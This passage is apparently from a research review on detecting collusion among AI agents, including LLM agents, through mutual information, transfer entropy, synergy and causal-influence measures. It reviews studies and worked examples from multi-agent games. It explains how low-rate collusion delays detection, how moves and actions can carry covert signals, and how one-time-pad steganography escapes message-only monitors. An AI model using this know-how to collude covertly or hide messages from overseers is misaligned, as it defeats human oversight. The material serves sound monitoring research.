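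Papadopoulos and Psannis tested a more demanding version, which estimates transfer entropy across runs at each round and then averages over rounds to avoid mixing early and late behaviour. It flagged 1 of 30 unconnected pairs in the social dilemma and 2 of 30 in the coordination game. These rates are far below 100%, but 30 tests are too few to show that it works better than block shuffling. Each test also needed many runs, with 50 used in the social dilemma and 30 in the coordination game.

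### Agents that change during deployment

Most language-model agents don't update their weights while they work, but their behaviour can still drift as they accumulate messages and memories. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents stored memories of a user's personality, such as impatience or a concern with cost. In all eight models tested, these memories made the agents choose worse settings when using software tools for unrelated tasks. The rate of degraded settings was 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. Two agents that built up such memories separately could drift at the same time without any contact.

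Agents can also change within a single conversation. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), groups of three language-model agents made increasingly similar choices over ten rounds of a repeated game. But *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found no detectable change in how language models bid over 15 rounds of an auction.

A monitor should therefore check for drift in each case, even if the record is short. If sellers change as sharply as those in the two-seller example, an ordinary shuffle test would flag most unconnected pairs after about 100 rounds.

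False alarms matter for tools that monitor agents live. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) estimates conditional transfer entropy between language-model agents as they work, to detect harmful influence spreading through a group. The paper presents the system's ability to work without harmless runs for calibration as an advantage. The system conditions on a moving average of the receiving agent's past, which may correct for some drift. Running it on agents that never met would show whether this correction is enough to prevent false alarms.

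### What two small games leave open

The agents in the main experiment had two possible actions and saw very little of their surroundings, and the analysis covered one round of history. A version with continuous actions and a nearest-neighbour estimator failed in the same way, flagging 39 of 40 unconnected pairs. Block shuffling reduced that to 4, but 40 pairs are too few to tell whether the true rate is close to 5%. None of the agents used language, and the links the tests had to find were copied actions, which are simpler than learned responses.

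The cause of the failure extends well beyond the games, since independent coin tosses reproduce it. Block shuffling may not work as generally. It kept false positives close to 5% in the one-learner social dilemma, the coordination game and the mixed group of learners and programmed agents, but not in a social dilemma with four learners. The experiment also tested only pairs of agents, so it doesn't show how drift affects measures of synergy in larger groups.

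A monitor can measure its own false-positive rate by running the complete analysis on agents from separate runs. If it has only one run, it could do as Papadopoulos and Psannis did and add an agent that drifts like the others but ignores everything they do. Any influence the test finds on that agent is false. If neither control is available and the origin and speed of the drift are unknown, none of the repairs that Papadopoulos and Psannis tested is reliable.

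## Do colluding players give themselves away in games?

Colluding players often give themselves away in simple games. When honest players move at the same time and choose separately, one player's move carries no information about another's, so colluders who coordinate their moves stand out. *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) builds a detector on this idea and reports that mutual information between agents' actions is a good indicator of collusion. The detector found varying levels of collusion in iterated rock-paper-scissors. The paper also extends the method to poker, where honest players' moves do depend on each other.

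### Rock-paper-scissors

The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose rock, paper or scissors at random, each a third of the time. Nobody can exploit a player who does this, and the player has no reason to react to earlier rounds. The mutual information between two such players' throws is 0. It is also 0 if a player has a bad habit, such as throwing rock half the time, as long as neither player reacts to earlier rounds.

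Suppose three players, A, B and C, play rock-paper-scissors and each stake one chip per round. If exactly two different throws appear, whoever made the winning throw takes all three chips, and two winners split them. Otherwise everyone gets their chip back. The game is fair when all three play at random. But A and B can secretly agree never to make the same throw, while each one's throws, viewed alone, still look perfectly random. C can then never win alone, and loses a sixth of a chip per round on average whatever C throws.

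A's and B's throws each have log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of entropy. Only six of the nine combinations now occur, so the pair has log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, and the mutual information is about 0.58 bits. The table shows what happens if A and B collude in only some rounds, chosen at random. The last column estimates how many rounds a monitor would need for 80% power at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Share of rounds with collusion | Mutual information (bits) | C's average loss per round (chips) | Rounds needed |
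|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.585 | 0.167 | about 20 |
| 50% | 0.102 | 0.083 | about 90 |
| 25% | 0.024 | 0.042 | about 370 |
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.017 | about 2,400 |

Players who collude less often can take more chips from C before the monitor has enough data to detect them. As collusion decreases, C's loss per round falls in proportion, but the mutual information falls roughly with the square of the amount of collusion. A pair that colludes in every round takes about 3 chips before detection, while a pair that colludes in a tenth of rounds takes about 40. These figures also assume that the players' habits don't drift, since drift alone can make unconnected learners look dependent.

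Some researchers rescale the measure to compare games with different numbers of actions. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), which uses language models to write reward functions for teams of agents, divides each pair's mutual information by the geometric mean of the two agents' entropies and averages the results over all pairs. Full collusion between A and B would score 0.585/1.585, or 0.37, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rescaled score is undefined for a pair if either agent always makes the same move, because that agent's entropy is 0.

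### When honest players react to the same events

Honest players' mutual information is no longer zero once they respond to earlier rounds. Suppose C throws at random, and A and B separately decide to always play whatever would have beaten C's last throw. A and B then always match, so their mutual information is 1.58 bits, nearly three times the score of the full-time colluders. Conditioning on C's last throw brings it back to 0, as conditioning on the forecast did for the two sellers.

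*A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains teams of agents with a common input, a hidden random variable that links their actions. Without it, the actions of agents that choose separately have no mutual information once the state of the environment is known. Colluders could link their actions in the same way with a shared list of random numbers.

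How strongly honest learners react to public information can vary a lot by chance. Papadopoulos and Psannis ran the same social dilemma with 100 random seeds and measured the mutual information between the public signal Q-learners observed and their actions. The mutual information ranged from 0 to 0.918 bits, with more than 0.6 bits in 66 runs and less than 0.3 in 16. A monitor therefore can't measure honest learners' reactions in one run and assume that the next run will be similar.

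### Poker

Poker players act in turn and can see each other's bets, so their actions are statistically dependent even when they play honestly. Suppose A raises in half of all hands, and B folds 60% of the time after a raise but 20% of the time otherwise. The mutual information between their actions is 0.12 bits, slightly more than for the pair that colluded in half of the rock-paper-scissors rounds, even though B may just be responding sensibly to A's raises.

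Public cards have a similar effect, because two players who see the same promising cards may both bet more. The monitor can condition on the public cards and the betting history, but in Texas hold 'em the first three public cards alone have 22,100 possible combinations, so the monitor would have to group similar situations. Conditioning on A's bet would also hide a secret signal that A sends through the size of the bet.

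Even the private cards are dependent, because they come from one deck. If A and B each draw a card from a deck of three, they never hold the same card, and the mutual information between their cards is 0.58 bits. Their cards have the same joint distribution as the throws of the full-time colluders. If they each draw one card from a full deck of 52, the mutual information is only 0.03 bits, but a small dependence can be statistically significant in a long record.

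A monitor who can see everyone's cards, such as the operator of an online poker site, can restore the zero by measuring

I(B's action; A's cards | B's cards, public history)

An honest B knows only its own cards and the public history, so once those are known, A's cards give no further information about B's action. If A has secretly told B its cards and B uses them, this further information is greater than zero. Measuring it takes a lot of data, since there are 1,326 possible two-card starting hands. The measure would also miss partners who only agree not to raise against each other, because they don't need to know each other's cards.

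*Information encryption in the expert management of strategic uncertainty* (2016) used a related split of private and public information to study real poker betting, although not to detect collusion. It applied partial information decomposition with a player's wager as the target, and the player's private hand and the opponent's public wager as the sources. Synergy between these sources can be part of ordinary skilled play, since the best response to a large bet depends on the player's own hand.

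### Signals hidden in moves

Players can also use their moves as a code. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Some tournament entrants submitted groups of programs in which some members sacrificed their own scores to help another. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* examined several suspected cases from tournaments in 2004 and 2005. Some suspects cooperated with outside programs whose ordinary error-correcting moves happened to trigger that cooperation. The paper concluded that collusion is essentially undetectable if the moves that trigger it are also reasonable for a player trying to win.

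Reinforcement learners can develop such codes themselves. In *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels* (2018), Q-learning agents played a winner-take-all version of the same game and could communicate only through their moves. They learned to coordinate, and their codes were so similar that agents from independent training runs could collude with each other.

If a monitor builds its baseline from new games between agents from separate runs, some of the play it treats as honest may be collusive. Pairing existing *records* from separate runs is safer because neither agent saw the other's moves. The risk that new pairs will collude depends on the game. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) rematched 500 pairs of Q-learning sellers from different runs and found an average collusion index of only 0.14, where 0 is the competitive level and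 1 is the monopoly level.

When pricing programs settle on constant high prices, the mutual information between their prices is zero. Economists have instead tested such programs by forcing one to change its price. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), which notes that high prices alone do not establish collusion, lowered one Q-learner's price for a single period. The rival then cut its own price, a response that earlier studies had interpreted as punishment. But *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes Q-learners that keep prices high without punishing each other, and this kind of test can miss them.

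Some detectors look for outliers instead of measuring dependence. *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games* (Greige, 2022) applied such an algorithm to two real datasets, each with more than 170,000 players. This approach suits large populations, where most players are honest and provide a baseline.

### Messages that nobody uses

When agents can send messages, a monitor might look for a correlation between the messages and what the agents do. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, showed that this can be badly misleading. They distinguished two things that communication requires:

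- *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does.
- *Positive listening* means that a message changes how another agent behaves.

In their experiment, agents signalled without listening to each other. Two agents played a game in which each chose from two, four or eight actions. Their rewards came from a payoff table that both could see and that changed randomly every round. Before acting, each agent sent the other a symbol, with no penalty for sending it. The agents were small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning for 250,000 rounds.

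Lowe and colleagues measured the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, which they called speaker consistency. The table gives the results in nats. For randomly generated messages, speaker consistency was at most 0.016.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Listener receives a random symbol instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
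| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The second row matters most. The agents' messages predicted their actions just as well when no message reached the other agent, so the correlation could not have come from useful communication.

The correlation came from the design of the networks. Each agent computed its messages and actions from the same internal layers, which had learned to separate games according to the best action. The message output therefore tended to vary with the action even if nobody trained it. When Lowe and colleagues gave messages their own network, most of the correlation vanished. They expected that the same kind of correlation could appear in any agent whose messages and actions share layers. That includes a language model that uses one network to write messages and choose actions,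 so a monitor should not treat a correlation between the two as evidence of a secret signal.

The listeners had little reason to attend to the messages, because they could already infer their opponent's likely action from the payoffs. When the researchers trained a separate network to predict the opponent's action, removing the message barely changed its accuracy.

### The causal influence of communication

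The mutual information between A's message and *B's* action tests whether B is listening, but it can miss a listener who uses every message. Suppose A tosses a coin to choose between two actions and truthfully announces its choice, and B plays the best response. The payoffs are random in each round, so B's best response is equally likely to be either action whatever A announces. Over many rounds, the mutual information between A's message and B's action is 0.

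The message and the payoffs together determine B's action, so part of the information is synergistic. In half of the rounds, on average, B has one action that is best whatever A does, so the message makes no difference. In the other half, B's best action depends on A's choice, and the message provides 1 bit. The mutual information between the message and B's action, conditional on the payoffs, is therefore 0.5 bits.

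Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure that handles this case, called the causal influence of communication. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix one game, including everything that B observes apart from the message.
2. Give B each possible message in turn and record the probability of each of its actions.
3. Weight the messages by how likely A was to send them, and calculate the mutual information between message and action within that game.
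4. Repeat for many games and take the average.

In their experiment, changing the message had almost no effect. The reported averages were 1.408, 1.797 and 2.303 nats for the games with two, four and eight actions. A message with no effect would give the minimum values of 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 nats, which are the natural logarithms of the number of available symbols. Only the excess over the minimum indicates influence, and it was at most 0.022 nats.

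The measure misses A's influence on B when what A sees completely determines its message. One message then has a weight of 1 in each game and the rest have 0, so the mutual information is 0 even if B would obey any message. A monitor can avoid this by weighting all messages equally, but it would then measure how much A could influence B rather than how much A actually does.

Calculating causal influence also requires running B on altered messages. Deleting a message is a poor substitute, because a neural network can fail on unfamiliar input even if the missing message was useless. Lowe and colleagues recommended altering messages over passive measurement, but their version covered only the listener's next action, so it would not detect a message that changes B's behaviour only ten steps later.

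Researchers still don't fully agree on what counts as listening. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) counts an agent as listening if it processes a message, even if it then decides to disregard it. No measure based only on actions can detect this kind of listening.

### Influence as a training reward

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version of causal influence at about the same time and used it to train agents. Agent k's reward at each step combined the ordinary reward from the game, e, with an influence reward, c:

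r = αe + βc

The weights α and β set the balance between the two. The influence reward is the amount by which k's action changed the other agents' plans, added up over those agents. For one other agent j,

c = D_KL[p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ p(aⱼ | s)]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the first is j's plan given what k did in situation s, and the second is j's plan averaged over everything k might have done. The average value of c is the mutual information between the two agents' actions given the situation.

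Suppose j goes north 90% of the time when k moves and 10% of the time when k stands still. If k moves half the time, either choice has an influence score of 0.53 bits. If k moves only 10% of the time, moving scores 1.79 bits and standing still scores 0.04, for an average of 0.21. A rare signal can therefore have a large influence when it occurs but a low average influence.

The experiments used two games in which agents collected apples. In one, the agents also had to clean a river for the apples to grow. An agent trained with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so agents that couldn't see the apple could infer its presence from the movement. Nobody had given the agents a code or asked for one. A monitor that read only a designated message channel would have missed this communication because the agent signaled through its movement.

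In a second experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave the agents a message channel and trained them to send messages that influenced other agents. In the river-cleaning game, the messages worked best when the sender's message policy was trained only on influence, not on the game reward. Agents that were influenced more also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in that game and 0.34 in the other, which suggests that the messages contained useful information.

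An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10% of steps. The mutual information between one agent's message and another's next action was high only when the researchers restricted the analysis to those steps. A monitor would therefore do better to look separately at the moments when a message could change an important decision.

High influence doesn't show that agents are working together well, or even that they are cooperating. Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that an agent might influence another's actions non-cooperatively. The training method *PMIC* was designed to address a similar problem. Its developers found that strong correlations also appear in poor collaboration and that simply maximising mutual information can make learning worse, so they rewarded mutual information between states and joint actions when it accompanied good results and penalised it otherwise.

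### What followed

Researchers still use influence mainly to make agents cooperate. *PIMAEX* (2025) builds on the influence reward to encourage exploration. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) trains one agent to send messages that help another adapt to new tasks. Without the causal-influence part of the training objective, the agents needed almost twice as many interactions to reach the same performance.

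*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still distinguishes signalling from listening, and tests both in a game where agents search for prey. In one example, an agent finds the prey and broadcasts a message, and a second agent that cannot see turns around on the next step and heads towards the prey. The paper measures listening by how much reward the agents gain when communication is switched on. This is convincing evidence that the messages help, but a monitor looking for collusion may not know which reward the colluders are pursuing.

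Newer detection work applies the same ideas to language models. *Beyond the Transcript* includes counterfactual influence on bidders' actions in its monitor. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* compares how an intended partner and an outsider react to the same messages, and *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* looks for coalitions in the agents' internal activations.

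No published study appears to have tested synergy itself as a way to detect collusion between reinforcement learners. The closest work, *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), uses information decomposition to study the internal representations of reinforcement-learning agents. It found that a measure of causal emergence, which is related to synergy, predicted how much reward agents eventually earned. This result is about how well an agent learns, and is little evidence of whether it is secretly working with another.

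## What do synergy tests find in groups of language-model agents?

Synergy tests find synergy in groups of language-model agents, but they are poor at identifying which individual groups are coordinating. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) had hundreds of groups play a guessing game and applied three information-based tests to their guesses. The agents could not send messages, and nothing in the task gave them a reason to deceive anyone, so the results give a monitor an idea of how honest agents score.

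### A guessing game without messages

Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents don't see each other's numbers or know how many others are playing. The game ends when the total equals the target.

The game is hard because agents that behave identically usually fail. The project page for *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) gives an example with ten agents and a target of 55. If all ten guess 5, the total is 50, too low, and if they all guess 6, it is 60, too high. Agents that react identically will switch between the two forever. To succeed, some must guess high while others guess low. Human groups reliably solve the game by settling into different roles.

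The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and ran 200 groups under each of three prompts:

- The *plain* prompt explains the game and tells the agent to guess the midpoint of the remaining range.
- The *persona* prompt adds a fictional character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- The *think-about-others* prompt keeps the persona and also asks the agent to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

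The third prompt includes an explicit instruction to coordinate, so a good test should distinguish the groups that received it from the rest. Every group that received this instruction also had personas, so the experiment doesn't show whether the instruction would work without them.

### The three tests

Riedl first subtracts an equal share of the target from each guess. With a target of 55, the share is 5.5, so a guess of 5 becomes −0.5. The ten differences add up to the group's total error, which is the macro signal, V. The main analysis then splits every variable at its median into low and high halves.

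**Emergence capacity** is the synergy S in two agents' current states about both agents' next states:

I(Xᵢ,ₜ, Xⱼ,ₜ; Xᵢ,ₜ₊₁, Xⱼ,ₜ₊₁) = R + Uᵢ + Uⱼ + S

Riedl computes S for all 45 pairs and takes the median. The main version uses I_min, which assigns one bit of synergy to two agents that ignore each other and repeat themselves.

**The practical criterion** compares how well the macro signal predicts itself with how well the agents predict it one at a time:

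Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

where the sum runs over all the agents. This test comes from Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, who also give an example of what it can find. Suppose ten sellers' prices each look like coin tosses, but whether the number of high prices is odd or even stays the same from one round to the next 90% of the time. No seller's price predicts anything, yet the odd-or-even signal predicts itself, and Ψ is 0.53 bits.

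But the monitor has to choose the right macro signal. If it tracked whether more than half of the sellers charged the high price, Ψ would fall to about 0.002 bits.

Like the whole-minus-sum difference, Ψ subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it, so it can be negative even when synergy is present. If ten agents all repeat one shared bit, Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct for this in stages in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*. For n agents, the first correction adds back n − 1 times the information that all of them share. The second also corrects for information shared by all but one of them.

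| Ten agents | Ψ | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even persists in 90% of rounds | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| All repeat one shared bit | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| One shared bit, plus one bit that only the whole group determines | −8 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine repeat a shared bit, one tosses a coin | −8 | −8 | 0 |

The third row contains a real bit of synergy that the uncorrected criterion misses. The last row shows that a single agent that doesn't share the bit is enough to disable the first correction. Riedl's study used the uncorrected criterion, which is a disadvantage in a game where all ten agents react to the same feedback.

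**The triplet test** measures how much three agents together predict the next group error, and how much of that the best pair among them would miss:

I₃ = I(Xᵢ,ₜ, Xⱼ,ₜ, Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

G₃ = I₃ − (the highest information from any two of the three)

Riedl takes the median of I₃ and the median of G₃ over all 120 triplets. One predictable agent is enough to raise I₃, so it is not a measure of synergy. G₃ is closer to one, but it also includes information that only the third agent has.

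### Results under the three prompts

Riedl corrected each score by subtracting the median score of shuffled copies of the same game, then tested whether the corrected scores tended to be above zero. The table gives p-values from those tests, except in the second row.

| | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Share of groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
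| I₃ | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The groups showed synergy under all three prompts by the practical criterion. Emergence capacity was clearly positive under the first two prompts and borderline under the third (p = 0.099). I₃ was positive only when agents were told to think about the others.

The two synergy measures therefore gave their weakest results for the groups that had been asked to coordinate. An alarm based on emergence capacity would have flagged the plain groups twice as often as those groups. The project page describes emergence capacity as significantly elevated under the think-about-others prompt, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's figures.

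G₃ was around zero under that prompt, so a third agent added little to what the best pair already predicted. Riedl concludes that the agents aligned in pairs because they all responded to the same group signal. In information decomposition terms, their coordination was mostly redundant.

A corrected I₃ of zero is harder to interpret. Riedl takes it as a sign of chaotic, uncoordinated groups, but a perfectly regular group can also score zero. Suppose all ten agents alternate between 5 and 6. Each agent's guess then predicts the next group error exactly, and I₃ is 1 bit. To make the shuffled copies used for the correction, Riedl cuts the game into two-round blocks and reorders them. Every block is "5, 6", so the copies are identical to the original and also score 1 bit, which makes the corrected score 0.

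Riedl also used a statistical model of the guesses, rather than an information measure, to test whether agents had developed stable differences, such as one regularly guessing higher than the rest. Such differences were more common when agents had personas, and even more common when they also thought about the other agents.

### No alarm for a single group

Only 21 of 600 groups (3.5%) had a p-value below 0.05 on the practical criterion, when chance alone would produce about 30. A monitor using this test on a single group would almost never get an alarm, and should give little weight to any alarm it did get.

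The evidence appears only when the groups are pooled. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values and tests whether the total is more extreme than chance would explain. The pooled p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶ under each prompt. With 200 groups, the geometric mean of the p-values must have been about 0.18 or less, compared with 0.37 if there were no effect. Most groups must therefore have shown slight signs of synergy, although hardly any showed strong ones. With p-values like these, a monitor would have to pool about seven similar groups for an even chance of a pooled p-value below 0.05.

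Pooling also magnifies small errors. If the shuffled copies are slightly less predictable than real games for some reason other than coordination, every p-value will be a little too low, and combining 200 of them can produce what looks like overwhelming evidence of coordination.

Emergence capacity was significant in about 32% of individual groups, which is more promising for an alarm, but it was significant more often in the plain groups than in those told to coordinate.

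### Trends and habits

Gradual changes in the agents' behaviour can cause false positives in the comparison with shuffled copies. Riedl describes the copies in the main text as time shifts that preserve each agent's own behaviour, but in the appendix as reordered two-round blocks, with all ten agents reordered together. Neither method preserves a trend. In experiments by Papadopoulos and Psannis, tests using circular time shifts flagged nearly all the learning agents that had never met. The block shuffling that worked best on those agents preserved gradual change by shuffling rounds *within* long blocks, whereas reordering short blocks scrambles it.

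The guessing game has a built-in trend because the agents start with large jumps and then make smaller ones. With a target of 55, agents that follow the midpoint rule guess 25, 12, 5, 8 and then 6.

Agents' individual habits can also produce a positive result. Suppose ten agents ignore each other, and each one's number varies around its average with a correlation of 0.9 between one round and the next. If the numbers follow a normal distribution and the monitor splits each variable at its median, Ψ is about 0.16 bits in a long record. The group total in one round predicts the next total well because it reflects all ten habits, but each agent's number predicts very little of that total. Reordering two-round blocks breaks half of the links between successive rounds, so the shuffled copies score only about 0.03 bits. Subtracting this leaves a corrected score of 0.13 bits, although no agent affects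 any other.

The pair test has the same problem. Two sellers who ignore each other and who each keep their price from one round to the next 95% of the time have 0.71 bits of synergy under I_min, compared with about 0.20 for the shuffled copies.

Riedl checked for trends in two ways. The first removed a straight-line trend from each agent's guesses. The second subtracted the guesses of a simulated agent that always follows the midpoint rule, which match the shape of the search better than a straight line does.

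| Data | Median corrected Ψ (bits) |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.187 |
| Straight-line trend removed | 0.073 |
| Simulated search subtracted | 0.110 |

Ψ remained significantly above zero in both checks, so these two kinds of trend don't fully explain it. But removing a straight-line trend cut the median Ψ by about 60%, leaving it no larger than the 0.13 bits that habits alone produced in the example above. That example shows that agents can produce a score this large without interacting, though it doesn't model the game, in which agents share feedback.

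Emergence capacity was less stable. When Riedl repeated the analysis with three bins instead of two, the checks gave opposite answers under every prompt:

| p-value for emergence capacity, three bins | Plain | Persona | Think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trend removed | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Simulated search subtracted | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl considers the second check stricter and concludes that only agents in the think-about-others groups complemented each other in ways that following the same feedback doesn't explain. He attributes the 0.991 to sparse data, which is plausible because the sample-size rule from Lorenz and colleagues requires more than 324 observations with three bins, and nearly a quarter of the groups finished before round ten. But sparse data is an equally good reason to doubt the 0.025. A separate check that used only the first ten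 rounds supports Riedl's reading better, since the practical criterion was significant only under the think-about-others prompt (p = 0.028).

A more direct control would use surrogate groups made up of agents that played in different games. Riedl had enough data for this, with 200 groups per prompt, but doesn't report such a comparison.

### Synergy and success

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts, so any benefit of coordination has to be found by comparing individual groups. This comparison is difficult because groups that fail keep playing and have more time to develop synergy, which can make synergy look harmful. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only, and reweighted the data to account for the 23% of groups that had already finished.

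Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination. Their interaction coefficient in the regression was 0.24 (p = 0.014), so each additional unit of redundancy multiplies the odds ratio for synergy by e^0.24, or about 1.27. Riedl interprets redundancy as reflecting a shared goal and synergy as reflecting complementary roles, and argues that a group needs both. That makes sense in this game, where agents have to follow the same feedback without all making the same guess.

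The evidence is moderate at best. Ten rounds are very few for estimating synergy, even with the bias corrections that Riedl applied. Another analysis estimated that the think-about-others prompt raised success by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, but the result was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.053).

### Four other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt. The table gives success rates and p-values pooled with Fisher's method.

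| Model | Success: plain / persona / think about others | Emergence capacity | Practical criterion | I₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% / 14% / 5.5% | < 0.001 | 1.000 | < 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% / 59% / 61% | < 0.001 | 0.015 | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% / 75% / 71% | < 0.001 | 0.662 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3 | 51% / 71% / 58% | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 1.000 |

Only emergence capacity was significant for all four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose groups mostly got stuck switching between too high and too low. Emergence capacity is therefore a weak indicator of coordination, because it can be significant for groups that can't coordinate well enough to finish the task. I₃, which clearly separated the prompts for GPT-4.1, found nothing in Qwen3 even though most of its groups succeeded.

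Qwen3 also needed a special instruction. Its agents often got stuck in endless reasoning when the feedback seemed contradictory, for example when 8 had been too low and 9 too high. They did not readily conclude that the other agents' guesses had changed between rounds. Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they were re-evaluating it more than once. Qwen3 then had by far the strongest emergence capacity of the four models, with p-values around 10⁻¹⁰ under every prompt. The extra line may have contributed to this result, because agents that repeat themselves score highly on this test even when they ignore each other.

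All five models date from 2024 or 2025. Stronger models may be better at predicting what other agents will do, so these results are a poor guide to how much current models would coordinate.

### Synergy as a requirement for emergence

The agents in the guessing game did what their overseer wanted. Their only connection was the public feedback, one bit per round. Each guess changed the total, which determined the feedback that all the agents read before guessing again. If synergy can arise this way, a monitor can't treat it as a sign of hidden messages or bad intentions.

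Riedl and Rosas propose that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to its task. They note that people who study language models, groups of agents and human–AI teams all use "synergy" and "emergence" loosely, so their claims can't be compared or properly disputed.

This requirement has the advantage of not depending on how researchers score performance. Some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger language models may have been artifacts of the scoring method. But synergy does depend on what counts as a part, which target is used, how far ahead it is predicted and how redundancy is defined, and Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't specify these choices.

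They add reporting rules that would make such claims easier to check. Researchers should say what their shuffled data preserves and destroys, rule out shared cues, habits and estimation bias, and choose a second redundancy measure that can disagree with the first. I_min and MMI, the two used in the guessing game, cannot disagree when agents ignore each other. Researchers should also run the whole analysis on simple systems with known answers, including one in which each source holds a separate bit, which would expose this problem immediately.

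Riedl and Rosas also warn that if the individual agents predict almost nothing, a positive Ψ may reflect the macro signal rather than synergy. For example, suppose a monitor uses total sales as its macro signal. Sales depend mainly on demand, which stays the same from one round to the next 90% of the time. Current sales then predict the next round's sales, while sellers who set prices by coin toss predict nothing. Ψ is positive even though the sellers did not act together. Rosas and colleagues' original theory excludes this case by requiring that the macro signal add no information about the future beyond what the agents' complete current states provide.

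Emergence in this sense requires synergy, so it is reasonable to require evidence of synergy before claiming emergence. But the same requirement is a poor rule for detecting covert coordination, because agents can coordinate without synergy. For example, if the members of a cartel all copy one price, they are coordinating through redundancy alone.

### A proposal to separate synergy from collusion

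*Critical Mass*, a 2026 workshop paper by Jenkins, proposes using information decomposition directly to detect collusion. The detector would extend the decomposition of time-delayed mutual information, the approach behind Riedl's tests, to distinguish benign synergy from adversarial collusion. It is one part of a three-part framework. Another part derives thresholds of group size, network density and communication bandwidth above which collusion sustains itself, and the third models how one compromised agent can corrupt others, much as a disease spreads.

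Jenkins reports that simulations across different networks and agent designs support the framework's predictions, but does not specify in the abstract which quantity separates benign synergy from collusion or how often the detector is wrong. Riedl's results suggest that the amount of synergy alone won't be enough to identify collusion, because it varies so much among honest groups. The detector would probably also need to consider what the synergy is about, such as an outcome that benefits some agents and harms others.

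## Can a hidden code escape these measures?

A hidden code can escape any measure computed from messages alone, and a good enough code can also escape measures that combine messages with the partner's actions. Even such a code cannot remove the link between the sender's secret and the partner's behaviour, because without that link it would achieve nothing. Measuring the link requires a record of the secret, which few monitors have.

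Steganography is hiding a message inside one that looks ordinary. The payload is the hidden content that the sender wants its partner to act on.

### The one-time pad as pure synergy

In 1949 Claude Shannon defined perfect secrecy as the condition that an encrypted message gives no information about its content. The one-time pad is the standard example of a cipher that achieves this.

Suppose seller A wants to tell seller B each round whether to hold its price or cut it, and both instructions are equally likely. The sellers share a secret list of coin tosses, the key. A's message is the exclusive-or of the instruction and the next toss, and B recovers the instruction with its own copy of the list. With M for the payload, K for the key and Z for the message,

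I(M;Z) = 0

I(M;K) = 0

I(M;Z,K) = 1 bit

These are the numbers from the exclusive-or market, with the payload as the target and the message and key as the two sources. Redundancy and unique information are both 0, so the whole payload is synergy. The same holds for any payload under perfect secrecy, because neither the message nor the key alone gives any information about the payload, but together they give all H(M) bits. A monitor can't compute this synergy because it has only one of the two sources.

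Perfect secrecy requires a key with at least as many random bits as the payload. Together, the message Z and the key K give I(M;Z) + I(M;K|Z) bits of information about the payload M. Under perfect secrecy the first term is 0, and the second can't exceed the key's entropy, H(K). Two sellers who share 100 coin tosses can exchange only 100 bits this way. If they use one toss to hide two payload bits, anyone who sees that the two messages match knows that the two bits match. Codes that are secure only against monitors with limited computing power can use much shorter keys.

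### What each observer can compute

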